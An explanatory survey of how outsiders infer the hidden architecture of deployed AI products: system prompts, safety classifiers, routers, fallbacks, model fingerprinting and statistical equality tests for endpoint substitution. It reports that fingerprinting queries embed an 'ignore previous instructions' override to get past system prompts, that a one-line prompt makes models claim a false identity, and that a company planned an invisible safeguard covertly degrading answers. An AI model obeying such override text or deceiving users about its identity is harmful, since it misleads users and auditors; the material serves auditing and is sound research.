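# Inferring the hidden system architecture of deployed AI products from outside

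## What can stand between a user's prompt and the answer?

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude is usually a chain of programs that includes one or more language models. The language models write the text, and other programs check the user's message, add instructions or documents to it, choose which model will respond, and inspect the response before anyone reads it. The deployed system is this whole chain. Outsiders have only black-box access to it, meaning they can send requests and see responses but cannot see the code, the servers or the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Inferring the architecture means using the responses to work out which parts produced them.

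The problem matters to anyone who relies on a named model. Companies sell access to models through endpoints, which are addresses where a customer's program sends requests. Each endpoint is listed under a model's name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers expect an endpoint to keep serving the same model, that researchers need it to do so to repeat an experiment, and that regulators who assess a model once assume the public still gets that model.

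### The path of a request

When a student asks a chat app how nerve agents affect the body, the question can go through several steps before the app answers. The order of the steps varies between products, and few products need all of them.

The app first combines the user's question with a hidden system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the company about tone, rules and available tools. Companies also use the system prompt to fix problems quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the problem. Developers who use the same model through an endpoint may not get that fix. System prompts can also go wrong. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified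 prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. A company may keep its prompt private simply because a published rule is easier to work around.

The system may then rewrite the question or add to it, for instance with notes from earlier conversations. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, distinguishes the request a user types from the context the model receives, which can include instructions, memory, retrieved material and descriptions of tools. Two requests that look identical on the screen may therefore reach the model with different contexts.

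A safety classifier, which is a separate model or rule, checks the prompt next. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of competing frontier models. The student's question is harmless, but it might still trigger one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger classifiers. When this happens, the system may refuse or use a fallback, which means passing the request to another model.

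A router selects which of several models answers. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, to choose between a fast, cheap model and a slower one that reasons at length. Four months later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the company removed it for free users and those on the cheapest subscription. Routers usually save money and waiting time, though OpenAI introduced one in September 2025 for safety. Usage limits can also change which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that a subscriber on the $200 plan who exhausts the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to a GPT-5.6 model.

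If the question calls for current or specialised facts, a retrieval layer fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the prompt. A cache may save work by storing the model's calculations for an opening that many prompts share, or by storing whole answers and returning them without running a model.

A model then generates the text, but it may not be the original version. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, reduces memory use and cost and usually preserves most of the model's ability. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, add that a provider under heavy load may send requests to a less busy variant of the model. They grant that the intent can be benign, but argue that doing this without telling customers breaks the implicit contract with them.

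A second classifier may inspect the answer. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes small classifiers that compare a harm score with a threshold, and large language models that act as judges and typically take five to ten times as long. A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. When this happens on Anthropic's endpoint, a program that streams the response receives the first model's partial answer and then a fallback model's continuation, while a program that waits for the complete response receives only an answer that the fallback model wrote from scratch.

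Lastly, the app displays the result. It may summarise or hide the model's reasoning, and ChatGPT can start showing a GPT-6 answer while the model is still thinking. The words and pauses on the screen are therefore an imperfect record of what the model did.

Companies sometimes want to keep an active component hidden. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, drew attention to a passage in its system card stating that the safeguards for requests to help develop frontier models "will not be visible to the user". They would make the model less effective by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adjusting a small part of its weights. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the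 policy within days, and flagged requests now fall back openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and quicker to release. This argument has some force, but it also supports concealing the component from auditors, whose work depends on probing. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard's existence in a document of about 300 pages, but had not planned to tell users when it acted on their requests.

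### What comes back

A person using a chat app sees text and little else. A program that calls an endpoint often receives more.

Some endpoints return log probabilities. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5, probability 63.7%), escalate the case (1.35, 20.2%), ask for clarification (1.0, 14.2%) and deny the request (−1.0, 1.9%). A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, here about −0.45 for looking up the order and −3.95 for denying the request. Log probabilities let an auditor see how likely the other tokens were, which the text alone doesn't show.

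Providers differ in how many log probabilities they return. Cai and colleagues compared eleven providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each step, while four others, including Anthropic, returned none. Chauvin and colleagues later found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models from many companies, returned log probabilities.

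Responses also carry metadata. In a sample response from Anthropic's guide, the request was addressed to Fable 5, but the model field lists Opus 4.8. The response also marks where one model handed over to the other and gives the category of classifier that caused the change. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers track changes behind an endpoint, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Metadata can immediately reveal what would otherwise take hundreds of queries to infer, but it is the provider's own account, and a deceptive provider could falsify it. It may also depend on where the customer buys access. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model served each answer, but according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it can use Anthropic's automatic fallback only on Anthropic's own endpoint and ignores the setting on the Amazon, Google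 and Microsoft clouds.

Token counts and timing are less direct evidence. Models divide text differently, so the letter "x" is one token for some and two for others. A delay before the first word may mean that a classifier stopped one model and a second had to start. But the second model can also answer later turns without this delay. After a fallback, Anthropic sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handover marker, though the model field still names the model that answered.

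### Four different questions

People who suspect something is wrong with an AI product tend to ask whether it is "really" the model they chose, which combines several questions that each need different evidence.

To find out which model is answering, an investigator compares its responses with the fingerprints of known models, the patterns that distinguish one model's responses from another's. Checking whether it is the advertised model requires a reference sample, a set of outputs from a source trusted to run that model. If the model's weights are secret, the only such source may be the company that made it. Checking whether the model has changed can be easier, because the investigator needs only the endpoint's own earlier responses, but this comparison would not show whether the endpoint was running the advertised model to begin with. To find out whether some other component is acting,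 the investigator has to vary the conditions that might trigger it. Even an explicit refusal is ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself produce the same stop code, and a separate field tells them apart.

Two products can have the same weights and still answer differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a perfect test of the weights would find no difference between them. But a customer who asks Fable 5 for help with a cyberattack may get an answer from Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 has classifiers that intervene and Mythos 5 does not. Products can also use the same model name for different models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for the company's chat product and left the version in two other products, Work and Codex, unchanged.

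### Why identical requests get different answers

Sending the same prompt twice and comparing the replies cannot settle any of these questions, because an unchanged system will often give two different answers.

The most familiar reason is sampling. The system usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and does not always take the likeliest. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading token. For a temperature T, the formula divides each score by T before converting it: the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where z is the score. Hydari and Iqbal's example gives these values:

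| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so sampling one unlikely token can change the rest of the answer. At temperature 0, the system always takes the highest-scoring token, which should remove the randomness.

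In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For the 2025 Thinking Machines article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

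He's explanation begins with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. *Stochastic CHAOS* also attributes the variation to operations whose order depends on which processor core finishes first, but He argues that these play no part when a model generates text. When He used software that fixed the order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26, so a provider has an ordinary commercial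 reason to tolerate the variation.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics processors also affected how much results varied. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the log probabilities fluctuated around a stable average.

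### False alarms, missed changes and unknown causes

An auditor has to test whether two collections of responses differ by more than ordinary variation would explain. A common method is to pool the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the original one. If that almost never happens, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

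Such a test can fail in two ways. Its false-positive rate is how often it flags a provider that has changed nothing. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, and at a false-positive rate of 5%, testing each one once would produce about nine false alarms even if none had changed. Power is how often a test detects a real substitution or change. At a power of 20%, a test misses four real changes in five, so a negative result is very weak evidence that nothing changed. Taking more samples raises the power but also the cost of testing, and detecting small alterations such as quantization generally takes more samples than detecting a swap between unrelated models.

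Even a test with few errors of either kind shows only that behaviour differs, not why. Chauvin and colleagues list possible causes that include further training, quantization, a new system prompt, different software and a different set of processors. They deliberately do not try to distinguish them, since any of them could disrupt a customer's work. Knowing that behaviour differs may be enough for a developer whose application has stopped working, but it is not enough for someone who wants to accuse a provider of selling a cheaper model. The same open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can perform differently across providers, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) attributes this partly to the templates that format the prompt and to the serving software.

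A slow answer is just as ambiguous. Willison learned from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-5.1 had a setting called Auto, which routed each question to a suitable model, and a model called Instant, which could decide to think before responding. To an outside observer, a long pause could mean either that Auto had chosen a slower model or that Instant had decided to think.

A hidden component may exist even when an audit finds no difference, because many components act only on particular requests. An audit of Fable 5 in its first days would probably have missed the concealed safeguard if it had used only everyday questions, however many.

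## Which model is answering?

### Asking the model its name

An investigator can start by asking the model what it is, since many models learn in training to give their own name or their developer's. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open-weight models and to quantized copies of them, 500 times each. The answers named a family, such as Gemma, and a developer, such as Google DeepMind, but nothing more specific. When the researchers asked about size or quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Asking would therefore not reveal that a provider had replaced a large Llama model with a small one.

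A provider can also instruct a model how to identify itself. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in a one-line system prompt that they were LLaMA, from Meta AI, and the models generally answered accordingly. A few replies contradicted the prompt, for instance by naming Mistral AI as the company that had trained the model.

Some models get their names wrong without being instructed to. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and that a model from Upstage identified itself as GPT-3. They usually attribute such errors to training on text generated by other companies' models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) treats naming the wrong creator and claiming to be the wrong model as separate types of identity confusion.

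Newer models vary widely in how often they misidentify themselves. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 of them with questions hidden inside stories, pictures or unrelated requests, and pressed any model that avoided answering. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations and GPT-5.4-Nano in almost none. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi. Krishna and Jain designed the questions to cause mistakes, and they expect models to do adequately when asked directly. But a model that normally identifies itself correctly can still repeat a false name from its system prompt.

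Repeated questioning doesn't help much either. In *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025), one language model questioned an app while a second graded the replies and suggested better questions. This method identified the right model out of 14 only 31.6% of the time.

A false answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi, so the mistake helps tell them apart. Fingerprinting uses such regularities whether or not the answers are true.

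### How fingerprinting works

LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and colleagues built for security testers, matches an unknown model to a known one. Researchers often compare later methods with it, and auditors have used it on resellers of model access. Its name comes from Nmap, a program that identifies a computer's operating system by sending it unusual network messages and examining the replies.

**Choosing the questions.** A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt or temperature. Many questions fail one of these requirements. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *AdaptPrint* that a request for a romantic poem can produce very different texts from a single model, while asking who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics gets much the same answer from every model.

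Pasquini and colleagues chose their queries from about 50 candidates by repeatedly adding whichever one raised accuracy most, stopping at eight. Four are about the model itself: who created it, exactly which model it is, how large its training dataset was and when its data ends. The other four are a greeting in a mixture of French, English and Spanish, and questions about how to build a bomb, whether climate change is a pressing issue and whether 9/11 was real. The bomb question is useful because models phrase their refusals differently. Three of the eight queries include a jumble of brackets and an order to ignore previous instructions, which help to override the system prompt.

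*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) shows how the choice of questions limits what a classifier can learn. Suppose two groups of models differ in only one respect, and a randomly chosen question has probability ρ of revealing nothing about it. Then m independently chosen questions all reveal nothing with probability ρᵐ, which for ρ = 0.6 is about 22% with three questions and 1.7% with eight. If the groups differ in several respects, the upper bound on the risk that the classifier does no better than chance is the sum of one such term for each respect and a term that shrinks as the number of known models grows.

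They also trained 100 variants of one small model, half of them on data that included politics and government. Five questions about politics separated the two halves much better than five questions on unrelated topics. Adding questions therefore helps much faster when some of them touch on the difference between the models.

**Collecting the reference answers.** The investigator doesn't know the product's system prompt or settings, so the reference answers have to cover many possible ones. LLMmap put the eight questions to each known model in 75 simulated apps with varied system prompts and sampling settings. Some also added retrieved passages or told the model to reason step by step. The apps for the final test used different system prompts and templates.

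**Turning answers into numbers.** An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LLMmap uses one to turn each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then condenses the eight question-answer pairs into a list of 384 numbers, which is the fingerprint.

LLMmap can find the matching model in two ways. In the first, a classifier trained on the reference answers picks one of 42 models. It was right 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with the first three. Its accuracy was lowest, about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with closely related models, including a version that another company had fine-tuned (trained further).

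In the second, LLMmap stores a fingerprint for each known model in a database and names the model whose fingerprint is closest to the unknown model's, measuring distance by the angle between the two. It was right 91% of the time. The database is easier to extend, because adding a model only requires asking it the questions and storing its fingerprint, with no retraining. Accuracy for models added this way was about 81%.

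### Lower scores in later tests

Other researchers who ran LLMmap got worse results. Bhardwaj and Mishra measured 74.4% accuracy, although their list had only 14 models. Li and colleagues measured 36.6% with a list of 27 models. Their figure rose to 57.4% when they cut the list to 12 and collected reference answers under a wider range of system prompts. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on the harder task of tracing altered models to their originals, and its first choice was right in 5 of 22 cases.

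All three works propose rival methods, so the researchers had some interest in the competing method doing poorly. They also chose their own models and prompts. But the drop is large, and Li and colleagues offer a plausible reason for part of it. Many of their system prompts were long and detailed, like those of real services, and could influence an answer more than a short question did.

Real products may also block LLMmap's questions. Li and colleagues checked the eight questions with OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of filters that developers can add to an app, and the jailbreak filter flagged four of them. When they paired the questions with 18 specialised assistants, the off-topic filter rejected 133 of the 144 combinations. If a pet-care assistant declines to discuss bombs, its reply may be the filter's wording and reveal nothing about the model.

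### Questions that adapt to the product

AdaptPrint avoids this problem by asking each product a question its ordinary users might ask. A separate language model writes the question, with enough detail to make the best answer debatable. One question for a shopping assistant was which of two espresso machines a couple with limited counter space and different tastes in coffee should buy. Only 3 of the 54 questions failed the off-topic filter.

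AdaptPrint then compares the product with every candidate model in three ways:

1. It puts the same question to the candidates and compares their answers with the product's.
2. It gives each candidate the first part of the product's answer, presented as the candidate's own work that a network fault cut short, and compares the continuation with what the product actually wrote next.
3. It writes a follow-up question based on the product's answer, puts it to the product and the candidates along with the earlier exchange, and compares the replies.

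The second and third comparisons rely on models assigning higher probability to their own writing than to other models' writing. Li and colleagues checked this on four open-weight models, and each generally gave the highest probability to text it had generated. A long passage of the product's text also gives the candidate models some of the context that the hidden system prompt created.

The similarity score gives equal weight to meaning, which an embedding model measures, and to shared short phrases. Each starting question requires two queries to the product and five to each candidate model. With one starting question, AdaptPrint ranked the correct model first between 56% and 66% of the time. With three, it ranked the correct model first 80.6% of the time and in the top three 90.3% of the time. The queries cost about 4.4 cents per product.

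AdaptPrint did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, mainly because that model writes long answers and the phrase measure penalises differences in length. A different measure fixed most of those errors but cut accuracy across all the models to 32.4%. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated services. The only real product tested was a Python chatbot on the platform Poe that openly named its model, GPT-4o mini, which AdaptPrint identified correctly.

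### Identifying a model by its style

Sometimes an investigator can read a product's answers but not choose the questions, for example when a company reviews the logs of an AI tool its staff use. The investigator can then use a text classifier to look for differences in style.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on about 10,000 texts from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. It correctly identified the source of a new text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal was in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model paraphrased or translated the answers, so the content must differ too. The last result helps outsiders, because a product may edit an answer before displaying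 it.

Bhardwaj and Mishra combined a classifier of this kind with LLMmap. They trained it on 14 models' answers to 5,000 everyday prompts, then tested both methods on 1,000 simulated apps. Each method gives every model on the list a probability, and the hybrid takes a weighted average:

P(model) = α × P(LLMmap) + (1 − α) × P(style)

Suppose LLMmap gives Qwen 50% and Llama 40%, while the style classifier gives Qwen 20% and Llama 70%. Averaging the two with equal weights (α = 0.5) puts Llama ahead, 55% to 35%. Averaging helps when the two methods make different mistakes. On Qwen models, LLMmap alone was right 70% of the time and the style classifier 87%, while their average was right 92% of the time.

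| Method | Models on the list | Answers used | Accuracy | LLMmap's accuracy in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 42 | 8 | 95.3% | – |
| AdaptPrint | 27 | 6 | 80.6% | 36.6% |
| Hybrid of LLMmap and style | 14 | 10 | 86.5% | 74.4% |
| Style classifier of Sun and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 97.1% | not tested |

The accuracy column isn't a ranking of the methods, because their tests used different lists and simulated products. LLMmap's scores alone range from 36.6% to 95.3%, depending on the test conditions.

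### Close relatives and quantized copies

Style classifiers do worse as the models become more alike. When Sun and colleagues used their classifier to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. On the hardest pair, the versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, accuracy was 63.1%, against 50% for guessing.

Text classifiers failed to distinguish quantized copies of a model from the original. Cai and colleagues quantized four models in two ways each and trained four types of classifier to tell each copy from its original, using 10,000 training texts per version. All 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. An investigator can combine weak evidence from many answers, so a classifier that is right 63% of the time on one text may be reliable over a hundred, but combining answers doesn't help when the classifier is right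 only 50% of the time. Detecting quantization therefore needs a different kind of test.

Fine-tuning can change a model's fingerprint a lot or hardly at all. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. A medical version differed most, and its outputs had begun to name OpenAI as its developer. The closest match was a version modified to stop refusing harmful requests, because it still answered most other questions as before. Fingerprinting could therefore misidentify a model without its safety training as the original.

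In 8 of 12 tests on fine-tuned Llama models, AdaptPrint named the original model as its first choice. This is the right answer for a company checking whether someone has used its model without a licence, but not for a customer who wants to know the exact version. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the licence question directly by testing whether one model derives from another. Its method applies the same perturbations to both models and compares how the responses change. It needs no training, and it outperformed earlier training-free methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark for this task.

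### Models that are not on the list

A closed-set classifier can only choose from its list, so if the true model is missing, it names whichever listed model looks most similar. AdaptPrint's 27 candidates, for instance, include no Claude model, so a simple ranking would attribute a chatbot that runs on Claude to another company's model. This error can occur even when the classifier reports a high probability, because it divides 100% among the listed models and assigns none to the possibility that the true model isn't listed.

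The usual remedy is to allow the method to return "none of these". Pasquini and colleagues found that typical distances vary too much between models for a fixed distance cutoff to work, so they trained a second classifier on six statistics, including the smallest distance to any stored fingerprint, the average and the variance. On ten newer models, it correctly classified whether the database contained the model 82.3% of the time.

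AdaptPrint accepts its best match only if the similarity score exceeds that of the second-best match by a set margin. Raising the margin rejects more unlisted models, but also more correct identifications. Li and colleagues got a reasonable balance with margins of 0.01 and 0.0125. The rule can also reject an answer that was at least right about the model family, because two siblings on the list may both match well and leave only a small gap.

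Fingerprinting thresholds that work on familiar models may not work on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on the number of tokens an endpoint reports for a prompt. The fingerprint performed perfectly on the endpoints used to develop it. On new endpoints, with the thresholds fixed in advance, it could assess only half of the cases. Among the eligible cases, it recognised only half of the related pairs. The paper recommends reporting "could not measure" separately from "different", since an auditor who merges them may accuse a provider because of missing data.

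Reference lists also age quickly. LLMmap's 42 models all date from 2024 or earlier, and only two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, are among the 27 that Li and colleagues used in 2026. Pasquini and colleagues expect a model to be missing only briefly after its release, because users can add fingerprints to a shared database, as they do for Nmap. That is reasonable for public models if someone maintains the database. A shared database doesn't help identify a model that a company has fine-tuned privately, because outsiders cannot obtain a labelled sample of its answers.

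Some methods take more work to update than others. A style classifier has to be retrained on thousands of new texts, whereas LLMmap's database needs only the answers to eight questions, preferably under several system prompts. AdaptPrint queries the candidate models again in every test, so its reference answers are always current, but someone still has to decide which models to include.

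## Is an endpoint serving exactly the model it names?

Fingerprinting can show that an endpoint is probably running a Llama model. A customer who pays for Llama-3-70B also wants to know whether the provider has quantized it, fine-tuned it or replaced it with another model from the same family. The classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained could not distinguish quantized copies from the originals.

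Simpler comparisons fail too. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts at temperature 0 on commercial endpoints and on local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the endpoints' answers never exactly matched the local ones. Benchmark scores are too coarse to reliably distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the original.

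An equality test instead compares many randomly sampled answers from the endpoint with many from a reference.

### Model Equality Testing

The best-known test of this kind comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with completion y, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the endpoint. The auditor picks a set of prompts and tests two hypotheses:

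- H₀ (the null hypothesis): P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the set and every completion.
- H₁ (the alternative): P and Q differ somewhere.

Both hypotheses refer to the chosen prompts and sampling settings, so an endpoint that passes on encyclopedia text might still fail on computer code.

To measure how far apart P and Q are, the test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two completions are:

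MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference completions of the same prompt, z and z′ are two completions from the endpoint, and E means the average. If the two sources are the same, completions are as similar across sources as within them, so the terms cancel.

Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel, named after the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. Dividing this count by the completion length gives a similarity between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the reference model returns "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", while the endpoint returns "a cat sat down" and "a dog sat down". The two reference completions match in three of four positions, so their similarity is 0.75, and the same is true of the two endpoint completions. The four pairs with one completion from each source score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and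 0.25, an average of 0.5. The statistic is therefore 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

To judge whether 0.5 is large, the auditor can randomly re-divide the pooled completions and recompute the statistic. These four completions can be divided into two pairs in three ways. The original division gives 0.5 and each of the other two gives −0.25. The p-value is the share of divisions with a statistic at least as large as the original, here one in three. Four completions can never give a lower p-value, however different the models are, so a real audit needs many more. If reference samples are easy to collect, the auditor can instead compare the reference model with itself many times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed value. Gao and colleagues used this second procedure for their main results.

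The Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one endpoint answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" half the time, and another answers "red van" and "blue car" equally often, the statistic for the two is zero. A kernel that counts only identical completions would detect this difference, given enough samples. But long completions rarely repeat exactly, so with a few hundred samples such a kernel usually finds no matches. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples for almost every kind of change.

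### What the test can detect

To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which model had written each completion. The models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, for up to 50 tokens, at temperature 1. The reference was the model at full 32-bit precision, and the alternatives were 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies and a watermarked copy, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical signal. With an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source and a false-positive rate of 5%, median power was 77.4%.

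The test was weak against 16-bit copies. This hardly matters in practice, because 16 bits is a widely accepted precision for serving a model. The differences between models matter more:

| Model | Power against a 4-bit copy | Power against an 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
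| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test flagged the 8-bit copy about as often as it flagged the original. Detection also depended on the prompts. In one comparison, the test detected an 8-bit copy 100% of the time with 25 French fragments and 11% of the time with 25 English ones. An auditor who used only English could have concluded that nothing had changed.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After one pass of training Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, power was above 50%, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. Power was 100% for swaps between unrelated models and ranged from 53% to 100% for swaps within the Llama family. The test also detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 in place of 1 at least 97% of the time, so a provider serving the right weights can still fail if its software ignores a setting.

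### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They flagged 11: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than $1. The findings apply to the services as they were that summer, and one company, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints while the researchers were collecting data.

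A pass was weaker evidence for small models than for large ones. Under the audit's conditions, the test always detected 4-bit copies, and it detected 8-bit copies of the two 70B models at least 92% of the time. For the two 8B models, it detected 8-bit copies 0% and 12% of the time. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed quantization. It was one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect outputs. The paper states that Liang is a co-founder of Together and that no provider saw the results before publication.

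Gao and colleagues write that some endpoints were further from the reference than an entirely different model would have been. Their main example supports a slightly weaker claim, because Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both at a distance of 0.03 from the reference. Perplexity's completions were also unusually alike. Asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, the endpoint gave the same publisher and year all three times, while the reference model's answers varied. A lower temperature could cause that even if the model were the same. Customers had reason to care whatever the cause, because the endpoint solved almost none of the problems in a programming benchmark, while the reference model solved 17%.

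Other flagged endpoints were not clearly worse. Amazon's Llama-3.1 8B solved 52% of the programming problems, between the 67% solved by the full-precision weights and the 39% solved by the 16-bit weights, both of which the audit treated as legitimate. Across endpoints and quantized copies, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39), and accuracy could be higher or lower.

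### Honest differences that look like substitution

Cai and colleagues doubt that such a test can be trusted, partly because it misses too many substitutions. When they repeated it on smaller models and their 8-bit copies, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false-positive rate of 5%. This matches Gao and colleagues' result for Llama-3.1 8B but not for Llama-3 8B. More samples can help. In a harder version of the test that compares characters instead of tokens, going from 10 to 50 completions per prompt raised power against 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%. Gao and colleagues estimate that audits of that size would still have cost less than $5 each.

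The other objection is more serious because it concerns false accusations. Cai and colleagues argue that honest providers use different serving software, which can shift a model's outputs enough to look like substitution. They name Together as a reputable company whose outputs differ noticeably from the reference. Together's endpoints passed the 2024 audit, which makes it an odd example, but later evidence supports the general point. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical weights on one type of graphics processor, at temperature 0, with five popular serving programs and a reference program. On a test of school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, and its answers differed on 27% of the questions. Pape and colleagues trace such gaps to default settings, which a provider could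 correct, and to small numerical errors from speed optimisations.

An auditor can respond by widening the null hypothesis. In the 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues used a composite null hypothesis that the endpoint matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights. They tested the endpoint against each separately and rejected the hypothesis only if both p-values were below 1%. The chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider that uses either version is still at most 1%, because the provider would have to fail the test against the version it runs. The same rule could cover other serving programs if the auditor can produce reference samples from each.

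Each configuration added to the list of legitimate ones also gives a dishonest provider another way to pass. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accepted between 16 and 19 configurations of a model as legitimate. With that list, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing had no power at 200 requests to detect a provider that used another model for 10% of them.

Their list included 4-bit weights, which some customers would consider a substitution. Which versions belong on such a list depends on what a provider has promised, so a statistical test cannot determine it. The benchmark *Token Arena* (2026) deducts points from providers that sell a noticeably different model under the ordinary name, but not from those that disclose quantization in the product's name, for example with "FP8" or "Turbo". This seems the right approach for consumer protection, since a customer who knowingly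 buys a cheaper 8-bit version has no complaint.

### Ranking the endpoint's answer among local ones

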